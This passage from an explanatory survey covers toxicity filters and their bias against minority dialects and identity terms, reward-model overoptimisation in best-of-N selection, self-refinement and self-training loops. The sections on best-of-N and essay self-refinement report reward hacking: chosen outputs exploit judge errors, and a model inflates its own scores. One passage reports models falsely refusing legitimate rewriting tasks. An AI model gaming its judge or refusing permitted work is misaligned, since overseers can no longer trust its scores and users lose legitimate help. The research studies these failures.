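Welbl and colleagues then asked 49 people to rate the toxicity of continuations, with at least three ratings for each. The average rating also fell, and models with lower Perspective scores mostly had lower human ratings, so the proxy score was still useful for comparing whole models.

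Perspective was much less useful for picking out individual toxic texts. After strong filtering, most of the continuations it still rated as likely toxic were harmless. They included a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90), a note on truffle oil (0.87) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95).

This is partly because a classifier's flags become less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer, just as accepted answers become less reliable on harder questions. If a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, about a tenth of its flags are wrong when 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, but most are wrong when only 5 are. Lowering the toxicity score further at that point would mostly remove harmless text.

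The mistakes also fell more heavily on some subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective flagged from the model with the strictest training filter, compared with 4.1% of those flagged from the unfiltered model. Across all of the unfiltered model's continuations, 0.7% used the word. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Not all of these flags were wrong. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

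### Lost coverage, and why average loss can hide it

Filtering also changed what the model could write about. Welbl and colleagues measured this with *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token of real text. Higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. With the strictest training filter, overall loss rose to about that of a model less than a third the size trained without filtering. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

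Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others, which widened existing gaps and created new ones. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but afterwards the loss was higher for sentences about the women. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but their loss rose the most.

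The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering increased the difference. Perspective flagged 27.9% of the African-American English tweets and 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets. It also scored the filtered model's continuations of African-American English tweets as more toxic, although human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both dialects.

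A large increase in loss is good evidence of lost coverage, but a small one proves little. Welbl and colleagues show why with an output filter that always accepts harmless-looking text and accepts flagged text with a small probability ε. By the reweighting formula, the filtered model gives a document x the probability:

filtered(x) = old(x) × c(x) / Z

Here c(x) is the chance of accepting x, which is never below ε, and Z is the average acceptance rate, which is never above 1. The filtered probability is therefore at least ε × old(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the bound:

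increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If a filter rejected all but one in 100 million texts that mention a female actor, the generator would almost never produce one, yet its average loss per token would barely change. The filter adds at most 18.4 to the loss on a whole document, and this is averaged over the document's tokens. The increase is therefore at most 0.18 per token for documents of 100 tokens and at most 0.018 for documents of 1,000 tokens.

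In practice, choosing the least toxic of four samples raised loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 across all the gender and ethnic groups, which would look reassuring without the bound. To learn what a filter removes, a developer has to examine the texts that come out.

### The same bias in GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in GPT-2. They compared PPLM, GeDi, extra training on non-toxic text and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. Their test material included harmless tweets in African-American English, each paired with a version in white-aligned English that had the same content.

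PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the white-aligned versions. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

That last figure overstates the effect on readers. Perplexity rises steeply when a method pushes even a few ordinary words close to zero probability, and GeDi's default exponent of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. The same effect appeared in human comparisons, but it was milder. When raters judged which continuation stayed on topic, they preferred GeDi's only half as often for African-American English prompts as for the other prompts. Every method was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in that dialect.

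Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Many annotators do not know African-American English well and mistake harmless phrases for insults. Much abuse also targets minorities, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

GeDi weights each candidate word by the classifier's probability raised to an exponent, so such a bias passes to the generator. If a classifier gives harmless sentences with "gay" a 0.5 probability of being non-toxic and comparable sentences without it 0.9, an exponent of 2 cuts the word's relative weight to 31%. An exponent of 10 cuts it to 0.3%, so a moderate classifier error can almost remove the word from the output.

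### Can a better classifier reduce the cost?

Despite these criticisms, people did find the filtered text less toxic, both in earlier tests of GeDi and self-debiasing and in Welbl and colleagues' study, where raters also saw little change in grammar or clarity. The uneven harms come largely from the classifier's biases, so Welbl and colleagues argue that a less biased classifier could reduce them. A higher threshold might help too. They removed training documents that scored above thresholds of 0.05 to 0.2, a range where Perspective is unsure, while the advisable threshold for moderating comments was 0.7 to 0.9.

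The reply is sound within its scope, but later judges have also shown bias against dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, then retested them with the questions and answers translated into African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. All 17 became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a question asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but it preferred the answer that gave the PIN away when the same exchange was in African American Language.

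All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. But the translations were made by software rules, and raters had found the output of some rules only moderately natural. On pairs written or translated by people, most of the models showed no preference for the white mainstream version, and several slightly favoured the other. The loss of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the difference in scores.

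Current language models can also be too cautious about toxic text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech politely. The models refused most often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. First passing the text through another language reduced wrongful refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%.

### Guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

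Researchers still use classifiers to guide word choice, though they now more often use reward models. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of ways to generate text from a trained model, lists classifier guidance as a separate category, with uses that include preventing false descriptions of images. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several systems that use rewards to steer word choice towards human preferences. Most reward models learn from complete answers and can score unfinished ones inaccurately. FUDGE addressed this problem. GenARM, a newer method, trains the reward model to score individual tokens.

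The technique of comparing two prompts is also still in use. In addition to its learned reward, *SyRuP* compares each candidate word's score under an operator's instructions with its score under a neutral prompt, and favours the words that the instructions make more likely. Self-debiasing used the same comparison to make words less likely.

Gradient steering like PPLM's is now also used in *diffusion language models*, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Some methods get a gradient by giving the reward model a blend of possible words instead of a real one. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that reward models are trained only on real words, so their scores are unreliable when the blend doesn't resemble any real word. Its method mixes the blend with an actual word drawn from the generator, in proportions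 that depend on how uncertain the generator is.

Guided generation is still slow. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) computes the reward gradient once and reuses it for several tokens, which made generation up to 4.4 times faster than guiding each token in turn, with similar quality.

Some researchers now reduce toxicity by changing the training data instead. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages before training, and its models did better than ones that relied on prompts or on a simple contrast between two sets of next-word probabilities. Rewriting a document can keep its subject in the training data, whereas Welbl and colleagues' filter deleted the whole document.

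The size of a reported gain depends on the judge that measures it. *DSCD* (2025), which adjusts next-word probabilities to make a model safer, reported an improvement of 4.85% when one classifier graded the outputs and 1.82% when GPT-4o did. Comparisons with older work will soon become harder because Perspective API is shutting down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann (2026) and nine co-authors also found that Perspective's owners had updated its model from time to time without announcing it or numbering the versions, so two studies that reported the same Perspective score in different years may have used different versions.

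## Choosing the best of many answers, and revising one answer repeatedly

Unlike classifier guidance, which steers a text word by word, best-of-N has a judge choose among N finished answers. A larger N gives the judge more good answers to choose from, but also more chances to overrate a bad one. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers measured the net effect of increasing N.

### A large reward model in place of people

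For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed true scores for far more answers than people could rate, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the *gold* model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then used each small model as the judge for best-of-N or for reinforcement learning, and tracked both its score and the gold score.

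As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-N with 10 answers selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48, on a scale where the generator's average is 0. With 100 answers, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model gave the pothole answer a higher score than the sponge, so its scores are also only an approximation of human judgement.

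### How far best-of-N moves the output

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence. For best-of-N, this depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is the average logarithm of the best-of-N weight, N × H^(N−1), over the chosen answers, where H is the share of the generator's answers that each one outscores:

KL = log N + (N − 1) × average of log H

Among chosen answers, log H averages −1/N, which gives the formula for the divergence. The divergence is about 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. The formula is exact when no scores tie, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives it as an upper bound for the general case.

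### Where the true score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. Both have to be fitted to data separately for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

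As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best-of-N curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold score is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. This peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

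The first 100 answers bring 94% of the possible gain, and 60,000 answers do slightly worse than 100.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score rose and fell at much larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

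The same curve describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### What a better reward model buys

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak from 1.25 to 1.67 and moves it from 1,400 answers to about 180,000.

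More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started out better, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score reached at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

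They found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question, training the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the gain for an idealised case in which true scores are independent and follow a normal distribution:

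gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so doubling the number of comparisons roughly doubles the number of answers worth sampling.

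The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 is a perfect fit. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

An answer usually wins best-of-N partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) relates this to what economists call the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

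Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Then:

expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the true scores and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the answer the judge scores highest out of 100 has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average true score of about 1.8. The rest of its proxy score is error. A perfect judge would have picked an answer with a true score of about 2.5 on average.

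Errors of this kind make selection less effective but never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

Rare scoring mistakes affect the chosen answer more often as N grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but always gets the top score. Best-of-N picks one of these answers about 1% of the time with N = 10, 10% with N = 100 and 63% with N = 1,000. By contrast, Wahi points out that adding the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

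### Asking several reward models

Scoring each answer with several reward models reduces the damage when one of them overrates it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean so that disagreement lowers the combined score.

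For example, suppose five judge models give answer A scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all five give answer B 2.5. A has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5, but B has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 1.9. Subtracting half the variance from each mean lowers A to 1.0 and leaves B at 2.5.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model too, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty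 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They also varied the *pretraining*, the training on general text that comes before any training on preferences. Reward models from different pretraining runs had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, yet any two of them ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

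In a summarisation test scored by a larger reward model, answers chosen by an ensemble of reward models with separate pretraining runs beat the starting model's answers 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But reinforcement learning exploited errors that all five reward models shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members' scores differ, and here all five rewarded the same patterns. This is stronger evidence about practical use than Coste and colleagues' result, because the preferences came from people.

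### Trusting the top score less

*Soft best-of-N* draws one of the N answers at random, with better odds for higher scores:

P(answer i) = exp(λ × s_i) / sum of exp(λ × s_j) over all N answers

This applies the reweighting formula to the sampled answers instead of all possible ones. With λ = 1, three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a 9%, 24% and 67% chance of being chosen. At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

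Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their artificial judge gave the true score to all but the top 5% of answers. Within that 5%, a higher score from the judge meant a lower true score. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N.

HedgeTune, their method for choosing λ, searches for the point where the average true score stops rising. It therefore requires true scores for a sample of answers, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. In tests on trained reward models, a well-chosen λ kept the true score at its peak, while ordinary best-of-N went past the peak. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0.

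### Penalising unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect when an answer is too unusual for the reward model to judge. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. Its predictions should be poor for unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward before choosing an answer, a method they call *caution*.

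They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any N, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |
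| Caution penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |

For one GSM8K question, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format had the highest reward of 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

The penalty worked best when used alone on the two harder sets, although the researchers had trained its network only on GSM8K. Choosing the most typical-looking answer beat choosing the one the reward model scored highest, which reflects badly on the reward model. Some of the benefit may come from favouring answers in the expected format. The penalty could also reject a correct answer that solves a problem in an unusual way.

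### A test with robot arms

Text experiments rarely have an exact true score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing best-of-N in a robot simulator. The generator proposes short sequences of arm movements from camera images and a written instruction. A physics simulation predicts the result of each proposal and scores it for safety and progress, and the arm carries out the one with the highest score.

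The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulation that scored the proposals. They misplaced objects, typically by about 15 centimetres, or made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They kept the simulation that carried out the movements accurate, so they could also score every chosen action correctly.

Across 60 test cases, increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 with an accurate judge raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty judges, more proposals still helped a little on average, but safe completion reached only 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. Some tasks went much worse. In one, violations rose from 40% to 80% between 5 and 50 proposals, but the researchers picked these tasks as striking examples and ran each only ten times per setting.

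A safety filter would not solve the problem. When objects were misplaced, a rule that discarded every action predicted to be unsafe still chose unsafe actions. Across the same set of decisions, it did so 95 times with 5 proposals and 161 times with 75. At its best setting, soft best-of-N raised the rate of safe completion by about 4 percentage points when the simulated arm responded wrongly, but by only 1.3 points when objects were misplaced.

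### A model that grades and rewrites its own essay

A judge's errors can also build up when a model revises a single answer repeatedly, even without training. In *iterative self-refinement*, a model writes or receives a draft, criticises and scores it, revises it using that feedback, and repeats. The feedback stays in the model's *context*, the text it reads before writing, and influences the next version.

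*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. In separate runs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. Both roles had a scoring guide covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Each essay went through five rounds of revision in each of four settings, giving 92 series of drafts per model.

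The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the drafts using the same guide. Three people scored each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same series. A copy of the judge without the earlier conversation in its context also scored each draft.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the human raters' scores, which fell in the last round. The fresh judge stayed close to the human raters, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as judge. Grammar was the only part of the guide on which human raters saw steady improvement.

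In the four settings, the author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge and the human raters was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, so a longer history alone was not enough to cause the problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and judge are the same model, they misread the guide in the same way when they share a context.

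GPT-4 also overrated its revised essays, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Because this comparison covers only two models, it is weak evidence that more capable models are less prone to the problem.

The same thing can happen when developers revise a reusable prompt against a judge's scores. Wahi describes a production system that had to find defects and explain its reasoning. One prompt change copied vocabulary the judge favoured. This raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

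### When self-correction works

Early studies often found that models failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside help. Newer results depend heavily on how easily a model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on revising their own answers. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. On this task, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

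On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In a word-association game, it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. A model that can't tell which answers need changing may make as many worse as it improves. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, so their results don't show whether newer models avoid the problem with the essays.

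Accuracy can rise after self-correction even when the reasoning is no better, because a grading program may be able to read the revised answer but not the first one. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes almost all of the change after self-correction to answer format in the small and mid-sized models it examines.

More capable models are not always better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposed that this was because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix.

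Models revise their answers much better with outside feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in one set of flawed answers by itself and 89% with feedback, while a small model fixed 26% by itself and 53% with feedback. The grading relied on the same feedback, so part of the gain may come from telling the model what the grader would check.

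## Training on answers the model has filtered itself

A developer can make the benefits of best-of-N permanent by training the generator on the selected answers. The simplest form of this *self-training* is a loop:

1. The model writes one or more answers to each question in a training set.
2. A check discards the answers that fail.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest, which raises the probability of answers like them.
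4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

The check can compare each answer with an answer key, which adds outside information in every round. If the model checks its own answers instead, any gain depends on the model being better at judging answers than at writing them.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches a known answer

Many question sets come with correct answers but no written reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write the missing reasoning. They showed it about ten worked examples and asked it to reason through thousands of other questions. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right and fine-tuned the model on it. They then repeated the process, using the latest model to write new reasoning but fine-tuning the original GPT-J each time to avoid overfitting.

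Questions that the model gets wrong add nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and then removed the hint from the training example. They call this *rationalisation*.

On a five-way multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to answer directly. STaR raised this to 68.8%, or 72.5% with rationalisation. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training to answer directly. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training to answer directly.

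Only the final answer is checked against the answer key, so bad reasoning can pass by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, and 23% of the accepted reasoning comes from guesses. With two options, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues say STaR struggles with yes-or-no questions for this reason. Sampling at a higher temperature also produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

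### Why accepted answers need variety

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues' *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) uses *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which runs the loop once with many more attempts. A model already trained on GSM8K wrote 100 solutions to each training question. The researchers discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original model on the solutions they kept and the human-written ones.

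Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), even though it solved the training questions most often. It averaged 88.7 correct solutions per question, but only 2.78 of them were distinct, compared with 5.25 for the smallest model. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on solutions pooled from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%. Keeping duplicate solutions brought no clear benefit, so the number of distinct solutions mattered more than the total number accepted.

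Ordinary rejection sampling also wastes information, because it discards every failed attempt and keeps no record of which mistakes the model made. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a model's wrong answers are more varied on harder problems, and that on many problems the model alternates between success and failure.

### The generation-verification gap

Without an answer key, a model has to mark its own work. Song and colleagues measured how much this can help by separating the quality of the filter from the effects of training. For a generator f and a judge g, their generation-verification gap is:

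gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

J is the average true score, which in the paper's mathematics tests is the share of correct answers. In self-training, f and g are the same model. If 50% of its answers are right before filtering and 54% afterwards, the gap is 4 percentage points.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible and averages over questions:

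relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The relative gap is the rise as a share of the distance left to 100%. On one question, a rise from 50% to 60% is therefore a relative gap of 20%, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a relative gap of 50%.

Self-improvement then has three conditions. The model's answers must vary in quality, or selection has nothing to work with. The judge's scores must be informative enough to make the gap positive. Finally, training must reproduce the filtered distribution closely, because:

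gain from one round ≥ gap − loss in training

The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge every answer once. They used base models, which have had no later training as assistants, because that training can already include self-improvement. They compared three kinds of judging:

- In multiple-choice judging, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
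- In chain-of-thought judging, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

These are the results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K when the model kept only answers that it scored 8 or higher:

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
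| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The gap itself shows no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grows. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of *pretraining compute*, the number of calculations used in pretraining. This pattern depends on the judging method, and it did not appear in the Qwen models trained as assistants.

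They conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, though the individual results are mixed. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model gained almost nothing or lost accuracy with nearly every method. With multiple-choice judging, the smallest Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points when it kept its highest-rated answers to each question, but lost 6.6 points when it kept every answer it rated at least 80% likely to be correct. The larger 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 also lost 5.6 points when it kept its highest-rated answers, while chain-of-thought judging raised its accuracy slightly.

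The filters made different mistakes, so combining them helped. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each filter alone and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Using a larger model as the judge also increased the gain, while using a stronger generator reduced it, presumably because its remaining errors are harder to spot.

Song and colleagues tested filtering on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Although solutions are easy to check in principle, by looking for repeated digits, most models gained nothing from filtering. The largest Qwen-2 model did improve, solving 8.8% of the puzzles before filtering and 25.8% after it.

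### Why the gains stop after a few rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, each of which judged its own answers by writing a short justification and then a yes-or-no verdict. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When the models judged by multiple choice instead, the gap vanished after one round. Two of the models gained more accuracy in the first round than the size of their gap, because they also learned to put the answer in the required format.

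The answers also became less varied. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Over the rounds, it rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models answered more reliably but stopped producing some rare correct answers.

In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Its judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers, because they look familiar, and 30% of the right ones. Each round of training on the accepted answers halves the odds of the right answer, so after three rounds its probability is 1.4%. The chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts falls from 65% to 13%.

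The loss occurred when a 72-billion-parameter model judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when Song and colleagues filtered with an answer key. A stronger judge therefore doesn't prevent the loss if it still accepts some of the generator's frequent mistakes.

### Facts are harder to filter

Filtering made almost no difference on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, and it uses the same knowledge to judge an answer as to give one.

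This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues, who found that models learn to confirm a fact before they can state it. When they continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to state the earlier facts but could often still recognise them. Asked about basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise the accuracy of the answers it kept from 50% to 87%.

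They may well not hold for self-training, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, while a self-training loop has to catch errors plausible enough for the model to have written. Their test on weekly music charts suggests that such errors are harder to reject. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 accepted a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week more often than a random song from the top ten. More reasoning did not close this gap for either model, and smaller versions of both were more likely to accept any answer proposed in the question. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training, so Song and colleagues' result is more direct evidence, although it comes from older models and covers only the multiple-choice method.

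### Model collapse and what a filter adds

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse, a problem known as *model collapse*. This happens partly because subjects can drop out of the training sample by chance. If 1% of a model's texts are about some subject, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none about it. The next model then learns nothing about the subject from that sample, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back.

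Filtering can prevent this if the judge has information that the generator lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. When a discriminator kept only the tenth of the images of each digit that it rated most realistic, the generated images' distance from real ones fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the discriminator had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so the filter was passing on information from real data. Discriminators trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

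Yi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple statistical model in which each round moves the generator's estimate closer to the judge's belief. With enough accepted samples, the distance after k rounds is at most:

distance from the judge's belief ≤ ρ^k × starting distance, where ρ is below 1

Suppose the true value is 10, the generator's first estimate is 8, the judge's estimate is 11, and each round halves the gap between them. The generator's estimates are then 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and so on, approaching 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter judge makes the estimates approach 11 faster but does not change that limit.

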